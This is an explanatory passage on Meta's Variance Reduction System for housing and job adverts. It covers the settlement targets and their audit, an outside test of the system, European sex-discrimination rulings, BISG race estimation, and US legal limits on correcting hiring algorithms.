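In January 2023, the parties agreed on staged targets, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out in a letter to the court. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, then checked Meta's results every four months. The table gives the share of housing adverts with at least 300 views that stayed within each limit. The early results come from Guidehouse's first report and the later ones from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

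| Variance | Target for April 2023 | Result | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target shown, sometimes narrowly. In late 2023, Guidehouse reported that 81.3% of adverts were within the 10% limit for race, against the final target of 80.1%. Even in mid-2024, about one advert in six exceeded that limit.

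A variance of 10% also allows large differences in exposure. In the example above, the eligible audience had equal numbers of women and men, but women got 40% of the views and men got 60%. Women therefore got 0.67 times as many views as men, which would fail the four-fifths rule if the rule applied to adverts. The limit is weakest for small groups. If Hispanic users are 8% of an advert's eligible audience and none of them sees it, the variance can be as low as 8%, which is within the limit.

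Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this is weak confirmation because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Its tests with invented data are more informative. Meta ran the same invented adverts through its system 30 times, with fresh privacy noise each time. The average variance was 6.37% with the noise and 6.41% without it, but one advert's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1% even though its audience never changed. The noise barely affects a count of how many adverts comply, but it can make the figure nearly useless for a single advert, which is what a particular employer would want to check.

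Meta proposed the reviewer, Guidehouse, and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test adverts of its own and received no information about costs.

The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no request to change the term's length. Meta's duties applied only during that term, so the agreement no longer requires it to run the VRS, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. Job adverts never had targets that the court could enforce.

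### What the outside test found

Imana and colleagues found a way to switch the VRS on and off from outside Meta. They bought adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each advert once normally and once labelled as a housing advert, which activates the VRS. The reverse, running a housing advert without the label, would have broken Meta's rules. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 views.

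Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and took black voters from some regions and white voters from others. They then counted views from the regions where they had selected black voters as views by black users.

The researchers ran 36 pairs, half to measure sex and half to measure race. The variance for race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS. With it, the variance was below 10% for every advert and below 5% for 15 of them. There was little to correct for sex, since 15 of the 18 adverts were already below 5% without the VRS. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the adverts that the VRS had adjusted, which makes the system look somewhat better than an independent baseline might. Still, a fall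 this large and consistent is good evidence that the VRS reduced racial gaps in adverts labelled as housing.

On average, adverts with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six pairs for the hair product, which Facebook normally showed mainly to black women, both of the groups being compared lost exposure. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, meaning that the groups become more equal because the better-off group loses, while nobody gains.

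For job adverts the result was worse. The researchers labelled the hair-product advert as a job advert and ran it on three audiences:

| Label | Share of users reached who were black |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated eligible share was 42%. With the employment label, the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing adverts. The test used one product and cheap one-day campaigns, so it doesn't show how Meta treats real job adverts in general. But Meta has published no targets for job adverts, and this comparison suggests the VRS corrects them much less than it corrects housing adverts, so an employer that labels its advert correctly can't assume that Meta has made delivery even.

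Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets. The targets are based on views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also give every advert equal weight, however many views it gets. In a sample of almost 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The race target let 19% of housing adverts exceed the 10% limit. If housing adverts vary in size as much as political ones, Meta could in principle have complied while leaving most of the views uncorrected. The researchers do not claim that Meta did this.

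They then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for black men, black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single campaign under the VRS. Splitting the budget generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. The extra cost of the VRS therefore comes from how Meta designed it. But dividing a job advert's budget by race and sex explicitly treats people differently on those grounds, and an employer would need legal advice before trying it, even to widen access.

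### The European decisions on job adverts

Meta deployed the VRS in the United States. In Europe, it barred employers from targeting job adverts by sex, but this does not correct a skew that Meta's own software produces. The campaign group Global Witness bought test adverts in Europe without targeting them by sex, and more than nine in ten of the Dutch users who saw an advert for a receptionist were women.

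The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, ruled in February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. The test results were enough to require Meta to disprove discrimination, and the institute found that it had not done so. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the French equality body, reached the same conclusion about job adverts in France and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta disagreed. Neither body can impose a fine or order a change, though courts may take their findings into account.

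These cases went further than Galina Meister's because Global Witness did not need Meta's files. Anyone can buy an advert and read the breakdown by sex that Meta provides, but an outsider cannot see how an employer's other applicants scored. A correction for sex would also be fairly easy to extend to Europe, because Meta already knows most users' sex from their profiles and would not have to guess it.

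### Guessing race from a surname and a neighbourhood

To estimate race, Meta uses a method from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of US census figures, the racial make-up of people with a given surname and where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The results for all groups are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose 50% of the people with a certain surname are black, 40% are white and 10% belong to other groups. A man with that surname lives in an area that contains 2 in every 100,000 of the country's black residents, 10 in every 100,000 of its white residents and 5 in every 100,000 of its residents from other groups. The products are 0.50 × 2 = 1.0 for black, 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 for white and 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 for other groups. Dividing each product by the total of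 5.5 gives probabilities of 18%, 73% and 9%.

Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability reaches 50%, so it counts this man as white. If he is black, the mistake is systematic, because the method tends to miss black people who live in mostly white areas. They may differ from the black people it identifies in income, education and the adverts they see. A higher threshold produces fewer mistakes but leaves more people without an estimate. When Guidehouse raised the threshold to 60% in its invented data, the average variance fell, though the adverts had not changed.

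LinkedIn's system keeps the probabilities instead, which gives better totals but can still hide a gap. Suppose 1,000 users share a surname and an area, and 600 are black and 400 white. An advert reaches 100 of the black users (17%) and 200 of the white users (50%). Meta's method counts all 300 viewers as black. LinkedIn's counts each viewer as 0.6 black and 0.4 white, so 180 of 600 black users and 120 of 400 white users appear to have seen the advert, or 30% of each group. Neither method can detect a racial gap among people who share a surname and an area.

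These errors matter more once a system acts on the estimates. The VRS could meet its target by showing an advert to more white users whom BISG misclassifies as black based on their names and addresses. Guidehouse would not notice, because it relies on estimates from the same method.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data-protection law, found cruder guesses when it audited recruitment tools. It reported in November 2024 that some tools inferred applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names or applications instead of asking them. The office concluded that these guesses were often too inaccurate to monitor bias, and that vendors had often made them without a lawful basis or the applicants' knowledge. It told vendors to collect accurate information, as InfoJobs's design would do. Asking applicants is slower, but it lets them refuse to answer or correct their answers.

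### Why the same correction would not work on applicants' scores

An employer could in theory build a VRS for hiring. The software would track the share of women among the applicants it recommended and, whenever that share fell too low, raise the scores of later applicants whose records resembled women's.

US law restricts this kind of correction in hiring. In the 1980s, public employment offices reported scores on a general aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, so a black and a white applicant with the same number of correct answers got different results. In 1991 Congress made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Leaving sex out of the inputs, as Meta did, would probably not protect an employer whose software had learned to identify women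 from other information and add points to their scores. No court appears to have decided that exact question.

The objection matters because, under a VRS for hiring, an applicant's score would depend on who had applied before her. Two people with identical résumés could get different results on Monday and Thursday because the software had recommended too many men in between. This is tolerable in advertising, because someone who misses an advert today may see it tomorrow and nobody has lost a job they nearly had. Small numbers would add to the unfairness. An average InfoJobs vacancy had 211 applicants, and Meta's targets excluded adverts with fewer than 300 views, so much of what the software corrected would be chance variation.

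But the 1991 ban does not mention age. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. An employer whose model marked down applicants over 40 could therefore probably add the points back without breaking federal law, though some states also protect younger workers. Finding out why the model marks older applicants down would still be better than adding points back.

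### Changing the model for the next applicants

The other legal limit is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters' case, which shows how much evidence an employer may need before it discards results. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white firefighters passed the exam, compared with 32% of black firefighters and 20% of Hispanic firefighters. The impact ratios were 0.54 and 0.34, far below four-fifths, but the city still lost, by five votes to four, for discarding the results. It also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative that would have done less harm.

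Joshua Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that *Ricci* is a reason to build fairness into an algorithm at the start, because revising it after seeing a disparity might itself count as disparate treatment. If they are right, the law discourages employers from correcting disparities they find through monitoring.

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that this reads too much into the case. The firefighters had studied for a particular exam, taken it and earned places on a list, and the city then discarded their results because of race. People who apply after a model is changed have no similar claim to be judged by the old version. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim added that knowing about race while building a model is different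 from treating people differently because of it. If the finished model applies the same formula to everyone, many ways of reducing its bias are not disparate treatment.

For example, suppose the employer finds that the model rejects many capable women because it subtracts ten points for a career break.

| Response | Effect | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten points to every woman's score | Women without a break gain; men with one do not | Barred since 1991 |
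| Cancel last month's ranking and make a new one | People near the top may lose their places | Risky after *Ricci* without strong evidence that the old ranking was unlawful |
| Stop subtracting points, from the next vacancy onwards | Everyone with a break gains, including men | Probably lawful on Kim's argument |

The last response also addresses the cause of the gap. The internal repair that Karvonen and Marks tested is similar because the software applies the same operation to every résumé. If no single rule causes the gap, a vendor can train several models, keep those that predict performance about equally well, and choose the one with the smallest gap. Emily Black, Kim and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that less discriminatory alternatives usually exist because many models can fit the same data about equally well.

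Kim has the better reading of *Ricci*, since the Court let employers weigh such effects at the design stage. But her argument has been more open to challenge since 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, because opponents can now argue that choosing a model partly for its racial results is itself a decision based on race. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion suggests that the present government would be sympathetic to that argument. However, a federal appeals court in 2023 upheld a Virginia school's neutral admissions policy even though officials had adopted it partly to admit a broader mix of pupils, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. That case concerned the Constitution and a public school, so it helps a private employer only by analogy.

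Timing a correction is harder for a hiring model than for an exam. New Haven held its exam once, and everyone knew when the results were available. A vendor may score applicants every hour and retrain its model every quarter, so at any moment some people have scores, some have applied but have no score yet, and others have yet to apply. The safest course is to set a date for the new version, use it for every vacancy that opens afterwards, and record why it predicts performance at least as well as the old one. This does not help the people the old version rejected, who need a separate remedy, such as the interviews in the iTutorGroup settlement.
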